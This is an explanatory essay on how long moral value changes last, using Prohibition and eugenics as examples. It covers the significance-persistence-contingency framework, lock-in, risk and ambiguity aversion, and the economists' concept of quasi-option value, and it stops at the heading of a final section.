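# Lasting Value Changes, Moral Error and the Worth of Reversibility

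## Value changes, how long they last, and what it means to get one wrong

A value change is a shift in the moral views, norms or aims that guide a society or its institutions. The abolition of slavery and the spread of religious toleration are examples. Some value changes fade within a few years and others last for centuries. The longer one lasts, the more good it does if it was an improvement, and the more harm if it was a mistake. The people who bring about a value change can often influence how long it lasts, because they can pass an ordinary law or write the change into a constitution. They rarely know for certain that they are right. Philosophers and economists have worked on different parts of the problem of when to prefer a change that later people can undo, and how much to give up to keep it reversible.

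Suppose a generation is 80 percent sure that some moral reform is an improvement. It can adopt the reform as a statute, which the next legislature can repeal by a bare majority, or it can make the reform as permanent as its institutions allow. Permanence protects the reform from backsliding if it's good, but also makes it harder to undo if it's bad.

American temperance reformers faced roughly this choice in 1913, and *Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) describes their reasoning. Most of their earlier laws had not lasted. Maine banned liquor in 1851 and a dozen states followed, but all of these laws were gone before the end of the decade. Five states passed prohibition laws in the 1880s, but only Maine, Kansas and North Dakota kept theirs for long. A federal statute would need only a simple majority in Congress, so a shift of a few votes could repeal it. The Anti-Saloon League,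 the movement's most effective pressure group, therefore sought a constitutional amendment, which was harder to win but, in Kyvig's phrase, "impervious to change". Its supporters blamed alcohol for poverty, crime and lost wages, and saw the amendment as social progress. Forty-four state legislatures ratified the Eighteenth Amendment within thirteen months.

Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who helped write the Eighteenth Amendment, boasted in about 1930 that it had as much chance of being repealed as a hummingbird had of flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail. Three years later, Texas became the twenty-third state in a row to vote for repeal, according to Time's *Humming Bird to Mars*. Prohibition had lasted 13 years. The Eighteenth is the only amendment Americans have repealed in its entirety, according to the National Constitution Center.

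Hardly anyone now defends eugenics, the attempt to improve human heredity by controlling who has children. But Leonard (2005), in *Eugenics and Economics in the Progressive Era*, shows that eugenic reform was "popular, respectable and widespread" in the United States in the early twentieth century. Several presidents of the American Economic Association argued for it, and leading economics textbooks recommended it. One of those presidents, Simon Patten, wrote that "social progress is a higher law than equality". Indiana enacted the first eugenic sterilisation law in 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1927. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) estimates that state programmes had sterilised about 60,000 people by the Second World War.

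The Thirteenth Amendment, which outlawed slavery, was the first to prohibit private conduct, and the Eighteenth was the second, according to an essay from the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank. The Thirteenth is still in force, and almost everyone is glad that it's hard to repeal. Abolitionists and prohibitionists both acted with conviction and both used a constitutional amendment, so a generation can't tell from its own conviction whether its reform is more like abolition or Prohibition.

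### Errors of sign and errors of size

Some of a reformer's uncertainty can be factual. The Congressional Research Service's *The Eighteenth Amendment and National Prohibition, Part 5* (2023) recounts that in the Senate debate of 1917, Henry Cabot Lodge predicted that people would widely disobey Prohibition and that the federal government would be unable to enforce it. Events could test both predictions.

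But a reformer can know all the facts and still be unsure whether a reform is right. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) imagine a government that knows exactly what a carbon tax would do: it would make people alive now poorer and people in the future better off. The government's members still don't know whether to pass it, because they don't know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. This is moral uncertainty, which concerns what is valuable or right rather than empirical facts. It also arose in the debate over Prohibition. The Reverend Charles Stelzle argued in 1918 that the social costs of drink outweighed any individual right to it. Someone could have accepted all his figures on wages, jails and asylums and still have been unsure whether those costs outweighed the right to drink.

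A moral sign error is judging a value change to be an improvement when it makes things worse, or the reverse. Support for compulsory sterilisation was a moral sign error, and so was opposition to abolition. Prohibition is harder to classify. The National Constitution Center treats it as still open to debate whether the law's aims were justifiable or worth what it took to enforce them. The reformers may well have been right about the harm drink did and wrong about what a ban would do. If the ban did more harm than good, they still got the sign wrong, whatever the source of the mistake. The case for eugenics also relied partly on factual claims. Francis Amasa Walker, the most respected American economist of the 1890s, claimed that immigration had pushed down the birth rate of the native-born. A few critics replied that the birth rate had started falling before immigration rose, and Leonard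 reports that their colleagues ignored them.

An error of size is different. Suppose reformers believe a reform adds 10 units of value a year when it really adds 2. They have badly overestimated it, but they should still want it, and want it to last. Now suppose they believe it adds 1 unit a year when it really subtracts 1. This error is numerically much smaller, but every extra year does harm, and the reformers are trying to make the reform last longer.

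How much good or harm a value change could do matters even to someone who doesn't know whether the change is good or bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* compares an act that has a 51 percent chance of being slightly wrong with an act that has a 49 percent chance of being an atrocity. The first act is the better choice, even though it is more likely to be wrong. Being 80 percent sure that a reform is good therefore doesn't settle whether to adopt it, because it could be terrible if that judgment is mistaken.

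An error of size can also become an error of sign, because "worse" always means worse than some alternative. A reform that adds 2 units of value a year is better than doing nothing. But if it's permanent and blocks a later reform that would have added 5, then once the later reform would have taken effect, the result is 3 units a year worse than it would have been. People who entrench a mediocre improvement can be right that it's an improvement and still make a moral sign error about entrenching it.

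Calling a reform wrong presupposes a standard, and philosophers disagree about what that standard is. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, so a reform can be a mistake even if every later generation approves of it. Others take the standard to be what people would endorse after reflection, with accurate information, time to think and a fair hearing of the other side. On this view, sterilisation was a mistake because its supporters would have turned against it under those conditions, though it is uncomfortable that the judgement depends on whether they really would have. On either account, the opinion of an actual later generation is only evidence. Voters in 1933 had seen Prohibition at work, unlike voters in 1919, but they were also living through a depression, and neither fact makes their verdict correct by definition.

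### Significance, persistence and contingency

To say how much a long-lasting change matters, one needs to separate how good it is from how long it lasts, and both from how much of it would have happened anyway. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a formula for this. Take some feature of the world, such as a law or a norm, and some event that affects it. Let V be the total value that the feature contributes if the event happens, and T the length of time for which the feature is then present. Let ΔV and ΔT be the differences that the event makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened without it. Then:

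- significance = ΔV / ΔT, the average value per unit of time during the time that the event adds
- persistence = T, how long the feature lasts in total
- contingency = ΔT / T, the share of that duration which would not have occurred without the event

Multiply the three and the durations cancel, which leaves ΔV:

change in value = significance × persistence × contingency

So the formula is an identity and can't be false. It's useful because people can often make a rough guess at each factor when they can't guess the product. *Visualizations of the significance* (Jakob, 2022) illustrates two of the factors using the city of Oslo. Paying for flu vaccines and paying for snow sculptures both affect a single winter, but the vaccines matter more during that winter, so they have more significance. Stone sculptures are less pretty than snow ones but last longer, so they have more persistence.

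In a small example given with the formula, a feature could be present in any of four periods, and it is worth more in each period than in the one before.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Present without the event | no | yes | yes | no |
| Present with the event | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With the event, the feature lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. Two of those four periods are due to the event, so contingency is 1/2. The two added periods are worth 1 and 8, so significance is their average, 9/2. The product is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, the same as adding 1 and 8.

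The 9/2 is easy to get wrong. The feature's average value per period is 3 without the event and 15/4 with it. Someone who used either of those as the significance would get a total of 6 or 7.5. What counts is how good the feature is during the extra time, and that may be quite unlike how good it is the rest of the time. The formula also suits some events better than others. If an event makes a norm better without making it last any longer, ΔT is zero and the significance is undefined. For such cases the authors offer a variant in which significance is simply V / T and contingency is ΔV / V. In the example this gives 15/4 × 4 × 3/5, which is again 9. (When the outcome is uncertain there is a further catch, since one can't in general multiply the expected values of the three factors to get the expected change.)

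For an event that prolongs a value change, persistence and contingency are both positive, so they affect only the size of the product, and significance determines its sign. A moral sign error means getting the sign of significance wrong.

The formula also applies to a generation's choice between a statute and an amendment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reform would last 20 years as a statute and 100 years as an amendment. For the decision to entrench the reform, persistence is 100 and contingency is 80/100. If each extra year is worth 1 unit, entrenchment adds 80, and if each is worth −1, it subtracts 80. Without the amendment, later people would have repealed the law before those 80 extra years, so whether entrenchment is good depends on whether they would have been right to repeal it.

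Real cases are less clear-cut. By the time Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states, twenty-six already had some kind of prohibition law, though only about half of those banned alcohol completely. Much of the country would have been at least partly dry for some time without the amendment, so the contingency of national Prohibition was well below 1.

### Lock-in

Lock-in is the extreme case of persistence. Some writers use the word for a society frozen in place. In *Weak point in most important century lock in*, on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses it to mean that key things about society stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), which argues that advanced AI could let institutions preserve their values for millions of years, defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty. It counts a feature of the long-run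 future as locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer possibilities still having a non-trivial probability.

This definition concerns a fall in uncertainty and doesn't require society to stop changing. Human extinction counts as a lock-in event. So would the point at which groups of settlers had left Earth in different directions and could never again coordinate. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-run future, adds the case of the United States or China becoming the dominant world power after the invention of superintelligent AI. The winner's system of government might change dramatically afterwards, but which country had won could still make a large and predictable difference to how the future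 went.

A frozen-state definition is also hard to apply when people could change things but won't. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors reject this because it makes lock-in depend on who is able to change things. A ruler with total power can abandon an ideology at any time, but if that ruler will certainly never do so, the ideology is as secure as if no one could change it.

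The chosen definition has its own drawbacks. It draws no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary influence on the future, since "notable" and "much smaller" are matters of degree. The authors also concede that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to fix today's best guess from the settled views of a society that has thought for a long time and remains open to argument. Uncertainty has fallen in both cases, though only the rash decision looks alarming. Finally, the definition relies on the probabilities that an observer far better informed than the people involved would assign, so Senator Sheppard's confidence in 1930 that Prohibition was safe for good didn't make it locked in.

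### Reversible and correctable

Short of lock-in, a value change is reversible to the extent that later people can undo it without too much difficulty or harm. The statutes of the 1850s were very reversible. The Eighteenth Amendment was much less so, though it proved more reversible than its supporters hoped. It also matters what people can undo, since a legislature can repeal a sterilisation law but can't undo the harm to people already sterilised.

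The Anti-Saloon League had a good argument against preferring a reversible law. It feared that pressure from the liquor industry, or the votes of a growing population of immigrants who drank, would lead to a statute's repeal. Neither would be a reason to think the law was wrong. If a law is as likely to be repealed when it's right as when it's wrong, the power to repeal it doesn't help sort good reforms from bad ones.

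A cautious reformer should want a change to be correctable, meaning that it is reversible and more likely to be undone if it is wrong than if it is right. Suppose later people would repeal a bad reform with probability 0.8 and a good one with probability 0.2. The reform is then correctable. If both probabilities were 0.5, it would be just as open to repeal but not correctable. Even with the first pair of probabilities, later people would be wrong one time in five. A generation that starts out 80 percent sure that its reform is good, and then somehow learns that its descendants will repeal it, should conclude only that the reform is as likely to be bad as good.

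The generation in the opening example could cautiously adopt its reform provisionally, so that it takes effect but can still be repealed. Later people could then end the reform if it is a mistake. But it is probably not a mistake, and they could also repeal a good reform. If the generation's best estimate is that permanence has the higher expected value, how much of that value should it give up to keep the reform correctable?

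## What longer duration does to the expected value of a mistake

As long as nobody can learn anything new, someone who maximises expected value has no reason to be surer of a reform before adopting it just because it will last longer. Suppose a reform is worth +1 unit a year if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and its supporters give it a 0.7 chance of being right. (This example and its variations are hypothetical and don't come from the works named below.) Each year of the reform has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which adds up to 4 over 10 years and 400 over 1,000 years.

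A longer duration increases the harm if the reform is wrong and the benefit if it is right by the same factor. When the harm grows from 10 units to 1,000, the benefit also grows 100 times, and the standard deviation, which measures the spread of possible results, grows from about 9 to about 917. If p is the chance that the reform is right and T is the number of years it lasts, the expected value is (2p − 1)T, so T doesn't affect whether it is positive or negative. Supporters who are 51 percent sure should therefore want the reform to last for ever, and people who are 49 percent sure shouldn't want it for any length of time.

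Making the harm larger than the benefit doesn't change this. If a wrong reform does 3 units of harm a year, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 a year, and the supporters should reject even one year of it. So persistence amplifies success as much as it amplifies error.

The sum assumes that good done according to one moral view and harm done according to another can be measured on a single scale. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) argues that such comparisons between moral theories are meaningless. If that is right, the 0.4 is meaningless too.

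If the scale is sound, any reason for caution has to come from somewhere else. Right and wrong reforms might last for different lengths of time. Later people might learn whether a reform was right and be able to act on it. The good and the harm might build up at different rates. Or the people choosing might be averse to risk, or to not knowing the odds. The first three possibilities matter on any ordinary theory of choice, so people can only dispute how common they are. Philosophers disagree about whether aversion to risk or to unknown odds has any place in moral decisions.

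### When right and wrong changes last for different times

Let S be the value per year and T the duration, both uncertain. The expected total is then

E[ST] = E[S]E[T] + Cov(S,T)

The last term is the covariance of S and T. It is positive if better reforms tend to last longer, negative if worse ones do, and zero if duration is unrelated to quality. The chance of being right is still 0.7 in each case below.

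| Years if right | Years if wrong | E[S] | E[T] | E[S]E[T] | Cov(S,T) | E[ST] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.4 | 715 | 286 | 399 | 685 |
| 500 | 1,500 | 0.4 | 800 | 320 | −420 | −100 |

If right reforms last 1,000 years and wrong ones 50, the expected total value is 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 50 = 685. The expected duration is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 50 = 715 years, and multiplying that by the expected value per year, 0.4, gives only 286. The difference of 399 is the covariance between value per year and duration.

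If right reforms last 500 years and wrong ones 1,500, the total is 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 1,500 = −100. The reform is still probably right, and its expected significance is still +0.4, but of its 800 expected years, 350 are years of a right reform and 450 of a wrong one. A wrong value might last longer if, for example, its supporters silence critics. If supporters are 70 percent sure a reform is right, the total is positive only if a wrong reform would last less than 7/3 times as long as a right one. At 80 percent, the figure used for the generation in the opening example, the limit is four times as long.

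This is why one can't simply multiply the expected values of significance, persistence and contingency. For uncertain cases, MacAskill and colleagues define significance as the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration. Suppose the reform wouldn't exist without its supporters, so contingency is 1. In the case where the total is −100, significance by this definition is −100/800 = −0.125, and the product −0.125 × 800 × 1 gives the correct total of −100. Someone who scored the three factors separately might give +0.4 for significance, 800 for persistence and 1 for contingency. Each score would be a correct average, but the product would be +320.

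People should estimate how long the reform would last if it is right and how long if it is wrong, work out the total value in each case, and only then average the two. Multiplying is also safe if each factor takes account of the one before. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025) do this when they approximate the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century's catastrophes times the expected value of the future given survival.

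Reversibility can be worth some sacrifice if it makes wrong reforms end sooner than right ones. A reform with a 70% chance of being right is worth 285 more if it lasts 1,000 years when right and 50 when wrong than if it lasts 1,000 years either way. But if the same openness to repeal also ended right reforms after 500 years, the total would be 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 50 = 335, which is less than the 400 from a reform that lasts 1,000 years either way.

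A wrong reform can end sooner if people find out after 50 years that it was a mistake and repeal it. If they find out but can't repeal it, the reform lasts its full 1,000 years, and the expected value at the start is 400, the same as if nobody had learned anything.

### When good and harm build up differently

Discounting the future reduces the weight of distant benefits and harms alike, so it doesn't change whether the reform's expected value is positive or negative. The sign can change only if the benefits and harms develop differently over time. Suppose a right reform does good for only its first 100 years, because society would have come round to something like it by then anyway, while a wrong one does harm for as long as it lasts. For a duration T of more than 100 years, the expected value is 70 − 0.3T, which turns negative after about 233 years. The supporters should then want the reform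 to end after its first century. But if people gradually adapt to a bad rule, its harm fades while a good rule keeps doing good, and a long duration becomes more attractive.

### Aversion to risk

Maximising expected value means treating a 0.7 chance of 1,000 good years and a 0.3 chance of 1,000 bad ones as equal in value to 400 good years for certain. Many people would rather have the 400. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, allows this preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utility may be any increasing function of total welfare, so twice the welfare needn't have twice the utility.

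Suppose the utility of a total value v is 1 − e^(−v/100). A gain of 100 units then counts for 0.63 and a loss of 100 for −1.72, nearly three times as much. Someone with this utility function accepts the reform if it will last less than about 85 years and rejects it if it will last longer. Their preferred duration is about 42 years. They therefore have a reason to limit how long a reform lasts, even if they believe in it and have no prospect of learning.

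The result depends on the shape of the utility curve. Some philosophers put a ceiling and a floor on utility so that very large stakes can't dominate every decision. But according to the encyclopedia, these bounds lead to extreme caution near the ceiling and risk-seeking near the floor. If a mistake is already close to the floor, making it last longer can hardly lower utility further, so a floor makes very long mistakes easier to accept.

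The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a different kind of risk aversion, which gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. A gamble with two outcomes is worth the value of the worse outcome plus R(p) times the gap between the two, where p is the chance of the better outcome. This is ordinary expected value when R(p) = p, but if R(p) = p^k with k above 1, the better outcome gets less weight than its probability. Under this rule, the reform is worth −T + R(0.7) × 2T.

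This table gives the certain gain or loss that each kind of person would regard as equal to adopting the reform:

| | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4 | 40 | 400 |
| Buchak's rule, k = 1.5 | 1.7 | 17 | 171 |
| Buchak's rule, k = 2 | −0.2 | −2 | −20 |
| Utility 1 − e^(−v/100) | 3.6 | −7 | −880 |

Under Buchak's rule, the value of the reform still scales with its duration, T, as long as the value of the rest of the world is fixed. Enough risk aversion of this kind can turn a supporter of the reform into an opponent, but it can't make someone accept the reform for 10 years and reject it for 1,000. So whether "we should be risk-averse about permanent changes" supports reversibility depends on the kind of risk aversion.

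A single permanent reform does look worse than a series of short ones. Suppose a society can adopt either one reform for 1,000 years or a hundred different reforms for ten years each, and every reform has an independent 0.7 chance of being right. Both plans have an expected value of 400, but the single reform has a 30 percent chance of doing net harm, compared with about one in 100,000 for the series. In *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Stanca (2023) studies the dislike of risks that persist, using gambles over a person's consumption. In one gamble a single coin toss settles every future period, and in the other there is a fresh toss each period. Fresh tosses spread the risk, but with a single toss the person learns straight away how things will go, which some people value even if they can do nothing about it. Stanca calls people correlation-averse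 if they prefer the fresh tosses despite having to wait for the results.

Stanca's "persistence premium" is the most that someone would pay to remove the persistence. Stanca finds that the standard parameters in financial models imply an unreasonably high premium, so a society that borrowed its risk aversion from those models would probably give up too much to avoid lasting risks. The comparison also applies only partly to values, because repealing a reform and adopting it again doesn't count as a new coin toss. The hundred reforms have to be different, and mistaken for different reasons, but the reforms of a single generation probably share some of its blind spots.

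Risk-weighting has larger effects when the good outcome is improbable. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines that humanity has a one in 100,000 chance of a billion happy years and a one in ten million chance of a billion years as miserable as the others would be happy. Preventing extinction makes both more likely in proportion, which is excellent in expected value because the happy future is a hundred times as likely. But if k is 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 3 in 100 million and the weight on the miserable one rises to about 15 in 100 million. Pettigrew concludes that for any k above 1.5, hastening extinction is better than preventing it. A k of 1.5 is roughly the risk aversion of a birdwatcher who would take 35 new species for certain over an even chance of 100 or none, which is not extreme. Pettigrew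 expects many readers to think the conclusion refutes the moral premises, and takes no side.

One argument for letting a dislike of risk affect what is morally right is that other people will bear the consequences of a mistake. Pettigrew describes a mountaineer who must decide for a roped group of eight whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Three of them would rather turn back, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back even though the majority would go on. Buchak goes further and holds that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as cautiously as is reasonable. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Buchak thinks this should especially guide decisions that mainly affect future people.

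Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the mountaineering case better. They see little reason for anyone to adopt other people's attitudes to risk, except perhaps legal proxies and elected representatives. That exception would cover legislators voting on a constitutional amendment, but choices made now affect who will exist later and how those people will feel about risk. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born in the parent's turbulent twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up cautious. A different child, born in the parent's stable thirties, would certainly have a satisfactory life and would grow up bold. Judged by the attitude of whichever child is born, the parent should have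 made the other choice. Value changes make this problem worse, since they can also change a society's attitude to risk.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that even a very risk-averse person should work directly against threats that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, before trying to cut the future short. Similarly, a reformer does better to make mistakes easier to end than to make every reform short-lived.

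Risk-averse reformers also need to be clear about which risk they want to avoid. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes aversion to risk in how good the world is from aversion to risk in the difference one makes. In a version of its example, the world will be worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 21. B gives the world better prospects, but someone who dislikes risk in their own contribution may still choose A. Greaves and colleagues argue that this choice can't come from pure benevolence. Like option B, a legal protection for dissidents makes the world's prospects safer even though its own value is very uncertain, since it may turn out to be worth nothing under a decent government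 and a great deal under a bad one.

In that example B stochastically dominates A, meaning it has at least as good a chance of reaching any given level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney (2018) argues in *Exceeding Expectations* that when people are already uncertain enough about the value of everything else, many gambles with higher expected value stochastically dominate their alternatives. Risk aversion then does not justify refusing these gambles, unless one is willing to choose a dominated option. This may leave little room for risk aversion about a ten-year reform. A reform that lasts 1,000 years has larger stakes relative to the background uncertainty, so the argument is less likely to apply to it.

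### Not knowing the odds

Supporters of a reform may be able to say only that their chance of being right is between 0.4 and 0.9, rather than give a single number like 0.7. The expected value is then between −0.2 and +0.8 a year, or between −200 and +800 over 1,000 years. An ambiguity-averse person gives extra weight to the bottom of the range. Someone who looked only at the bottom would reject the reform for 1,000 years, but they would also reject it for ten, because the whole range scales with the duration, T.

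Duration does matter if the odds get vaguer further ahead. Suppose the chance of being right is between 0.65 and 0.75 for the first decade, but between 0.3 and 0.9 for later centuries. At the bottom of each range, the reform is worth +0.3 a year at first and −0.4 a year later. An ambiguity-averse supporter could then reasonably adopt it now but refuse to bind later centuries to it. The range plausibly widens like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses Robert Nozick's example of neolithic people trying to foresee their effects on the twenty-first century, even though they could hardly have framed the right questions.

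But ambiguity aversion is only one response to vague odds. The encyclopedia also describes a permissive rule, under which an option is acceptable if at least one probability in the range gives it the higher expected value. That rule lets the supporters either make the reform permanent or leave it easy to repeal. On another view, it is indeterminate which they ought to do.

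## How economists price the ability to change course

Even someone who doesn't mind risk and knows the exact odds can have a good reason to delay a permanent step, because they may later learn something that the step would stop them from using. Environmental economists studying wilderness and investment economists studying factories independently worked out how much it is worth to keep the choice open. The two groups measured slightly different things, and either measure can be zero.

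### Why cost-benefit analysis develops too soon

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a government should develop wild land, given that it can't undo the development and doesn't yet know what the land is worth untouched. Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, illustrate the problem with the geysers of Yellowstone National Park. The hot water underground could generate electricity. If the government preserves the park and later changes its mind, it can repeal the law that protects it and build the power stations. But if it builds first, pumping out the water will eventually lower the pressure until the geysers stop, and no known technique could restart them.

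Irreversibility can be a matter of degree, as with laws. A mature forest may regrow after loggers clear it, but regrowth can take centuries, so Fisher and Krutilla still count the clearing as a serious loss of options.

The benefits of preservation are uncertain too. In the 1970s a search in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn annually, and Fisher and Krutilla estimated that a successful hybrid could save around $4 billion a year in the United States alone. The plant grew in an area slated for development, and without the search, development would have destroyed it before anyone knew it was there.

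A conventional cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average and compares the averages. This ignores that people deciding later may know what the benefit actually is. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this shortcut may seem irrational, but says that "generations of benefit/cost analysts, including the present author" have taken it.

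Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developed valley will be worth 10 next period, and a wild one either 0 or 16 with equal chances. The wild valley is worth 8 on average, so an analyst who compares averages expects to develop it by next period, and will develop it now if that brings any gain this period. But a planner who waits and learns the wild valley's value will keep it wild if it is worth 16 and develop it if it is worth 0, which gives 16 half the time and 10 the other half, or 13 on average. Developing now loses the difference of 3, so it is worthwhile only if it gains more than 3 this period.

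On average, a planner who chooses after learning more does at least as well as one who must choose beforehand, because the informed planner can always ignore the information and make the same choice. This is a case of a theorem called Jensen's inequality.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, made a rough calculation for the Mexican corn, using simplified estimates of American supply and demand and hypothetical odds. Preserving the land had a 25 percent chance of producing any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion a year. Developing it had a 90 percent chance, with a maximum of $7 billion. The expected future benefit of development was $3.11 billion, about four times the $0.76 billion for preservation. Even so, the chance to learn before choosing was worth $0.33 billion, so the planner should develop at once only if doing so gains more than that in the first period. An analyst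 who compared only expected benefits would develop at once for any first-period gain.

### An older option value that depends on risk aversion

None of this assumes that the planner dislikes risk, which distinguishes it from an earlier idea that economists also call option value. Burton Weisbrod argued in 1964 that people who aren't sure whether they will ever visit a park might still pay to keep the possibility open, and that this adds to the park's value beyond what they expect to gain from visits. Later writers identified the extra amount as a risk premium, which is the most a risk-averse person would pay for a guaranteed chance to visit, minus the gain they expect from visiting.

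A risk premium can also count against preservation. Leaving a river undammed may bring floods or power failures, and a risk-averse person dislikes those too. Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman concluded in 1971 that this kind of option value is never negative, but Richard Schmalensee concluded a year later that it can be positive or negative. Anderson (1980), in *A note on option value and the expected value of consumer's surplus*, tried to reconcile the two conclusions. In 1997 Fisher reported general agreement with Schmalensee's view.

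Arrow and Fisher called their measure quasi-option value (QOV) to distinguish it from Weisbrod's. Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that QOV comes from learning over time and applies even to someone who is risk-neutral. So a reader who rejects every argument for risk aversion in moral decisions still has to account for it.

### Waiting with and without learning

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, uses a two-period model to separate the benefits of waiting. In the first period, the planner either leaves the land alone (x₁ = 0) or develops it (x₁ = 1). Land left alone can still be developed in the second period, but development is permanent. Between the two periods, the planner learns θ, which stands for whatever was unknown at first, such as the value of the wild land. Welfare is u₁ in the first period and u₂ in the second, with u₂ already discounted to the present.

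Developing now is worth the same whether or not the planner learns anything, since there is nothing left to decide:

V(1) = u₁(1) + E[u₂(1, 1, θ)]

Leaving the land alone in the first period has three possible values, depending on what the planner can do afterwards:

- Now or never: Vⁿ(0) = u₁(0) + E[u₂(0, 0, θ)]
- Postponement without learning: Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max E[u₂(0, x₂, θ)]
- Postponement with learning: Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[max u₂(0, x₂, θ)]

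The formulas for Vᵖ(0) and Vˡ(0) differ only in the order of "max" and "E", where "max" means choosing whichever x₂, 0 or 1, gives more. Without learning, the planner makes one choice for all cases and gets its average result, whereas learning lets the planner make the best choice in each case before the results are averaged.

Traeger then defines three quantities:

- net present value: NPV = V(1) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from developing now rather than never
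- simple option value: SOV = Vᵖ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the gain from being able to develop later rather than never, without new information
- quasi-option value: QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0), the gain from being able to use new information, given that the planner has waited

SOV and QOV can't be negative, because neither an extra option nor extra information can reduce the value of a well-made choice. Their sum is Vˡ(0) − Vⁿ(0), the total a planner gains by treating a decision not to act now as one that can be revisited later.

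The planner should develop now only if V(1) is greater than Vˡ(0). Subtracting Vⁿ(0) from both sides gives the rule:

act now only if NPV > QOV + SOV

The usual test, that a project's net present value (NPV) should be positive, compares acting now with never acting. But a planner who turns down a project today can still carry it out later, and so bears only the cost of the delay. Simple option value (SOV) corrects the test for this, and quasi-option value (QOV) adds the value of what the planner may learn in the meantime.

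A reform often becomes hard for later people to undo only once reformers entrench it. The model still applies, because x₁ = 0 means only that the planner hasn't yet taken the irreversible step. If the Anti-Saloon League had first won a federal statute, it could have postponed its constitutional amendment without postponing Prohibition.

### Two examples

Traeger's first example is a project that costs 1 and pays 2 or 0 with equal chances. Doing nothing is worth 0. The expected payoff is 1, the same as the cost, so NPV is 0. Delaying the project without learning anything is also worth 0, so SOV is 0, and a planner who ignored learning would be indifferent. But a planner who waits and learns the payoff will go ahead only if it is 2, for a net gain of 1 in half of all cases. QOV is therefore β/2, where β is the discount factor, the present value of one unit received after the wait. This is greater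 than NPV, so the planner should wait.

In a variation, the good payoff falls from 2 to 3/2. NPV is now −1/4, so the project fails the ordinary test. But abandoning it permanently would be a mistake, because QOV is β/4. The planner should wait, then go ahead if the news is good.

In Traeger's second example, the project pays 4 or 0. NPV is now 1, so waiting delays an expected gain. A planner who waits without learning still expects to gain 1, but later, so SOV is β. A planner who learns while waiting avoids spending 1 in the half of cases where the project would have failed, so QOV is again β/2. Waiting is better if β + β/2 is greater than 1, so β must be above 2/3.

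One can also compare the two sides directly. Delay costs 1 − β, because the expected gain arrives later, and learning brings in β/2.

| Discount factor β | NPV | SOV | QOV | QOV + SOV | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.35 | wait |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 1.05 | wait, barely |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 | act now |

The discount factor β depends on both the interest rate and the length of the wait. At 3 percent a year, β falls to 2/3 after about 13.7 years, so the planner should wait ten years for an answer but not twenty. At 5 percent, the longest worthwhile wait is about 8.3 years.

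With a discount factor of 0.6, QOV is still 0.30, even though the planner should act at once. A positive QOV therefore does not prove that waiting is right. In 1984, Freeman argued that QOV could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, reply that he had confused it with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They add that Arrow and Fisher had never denied that an irreversible step can be right.

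They describe QOV as a tax on development, just large enough to make a planner who ignores learning choose correctly. In the valley example, the tax would be 3. But they agree with Freeman that QOV isn't a separate benefit of preservation to add to the others. A planner who has already allowed for learning would count the same thing twice by adding QOV.

### Real option value

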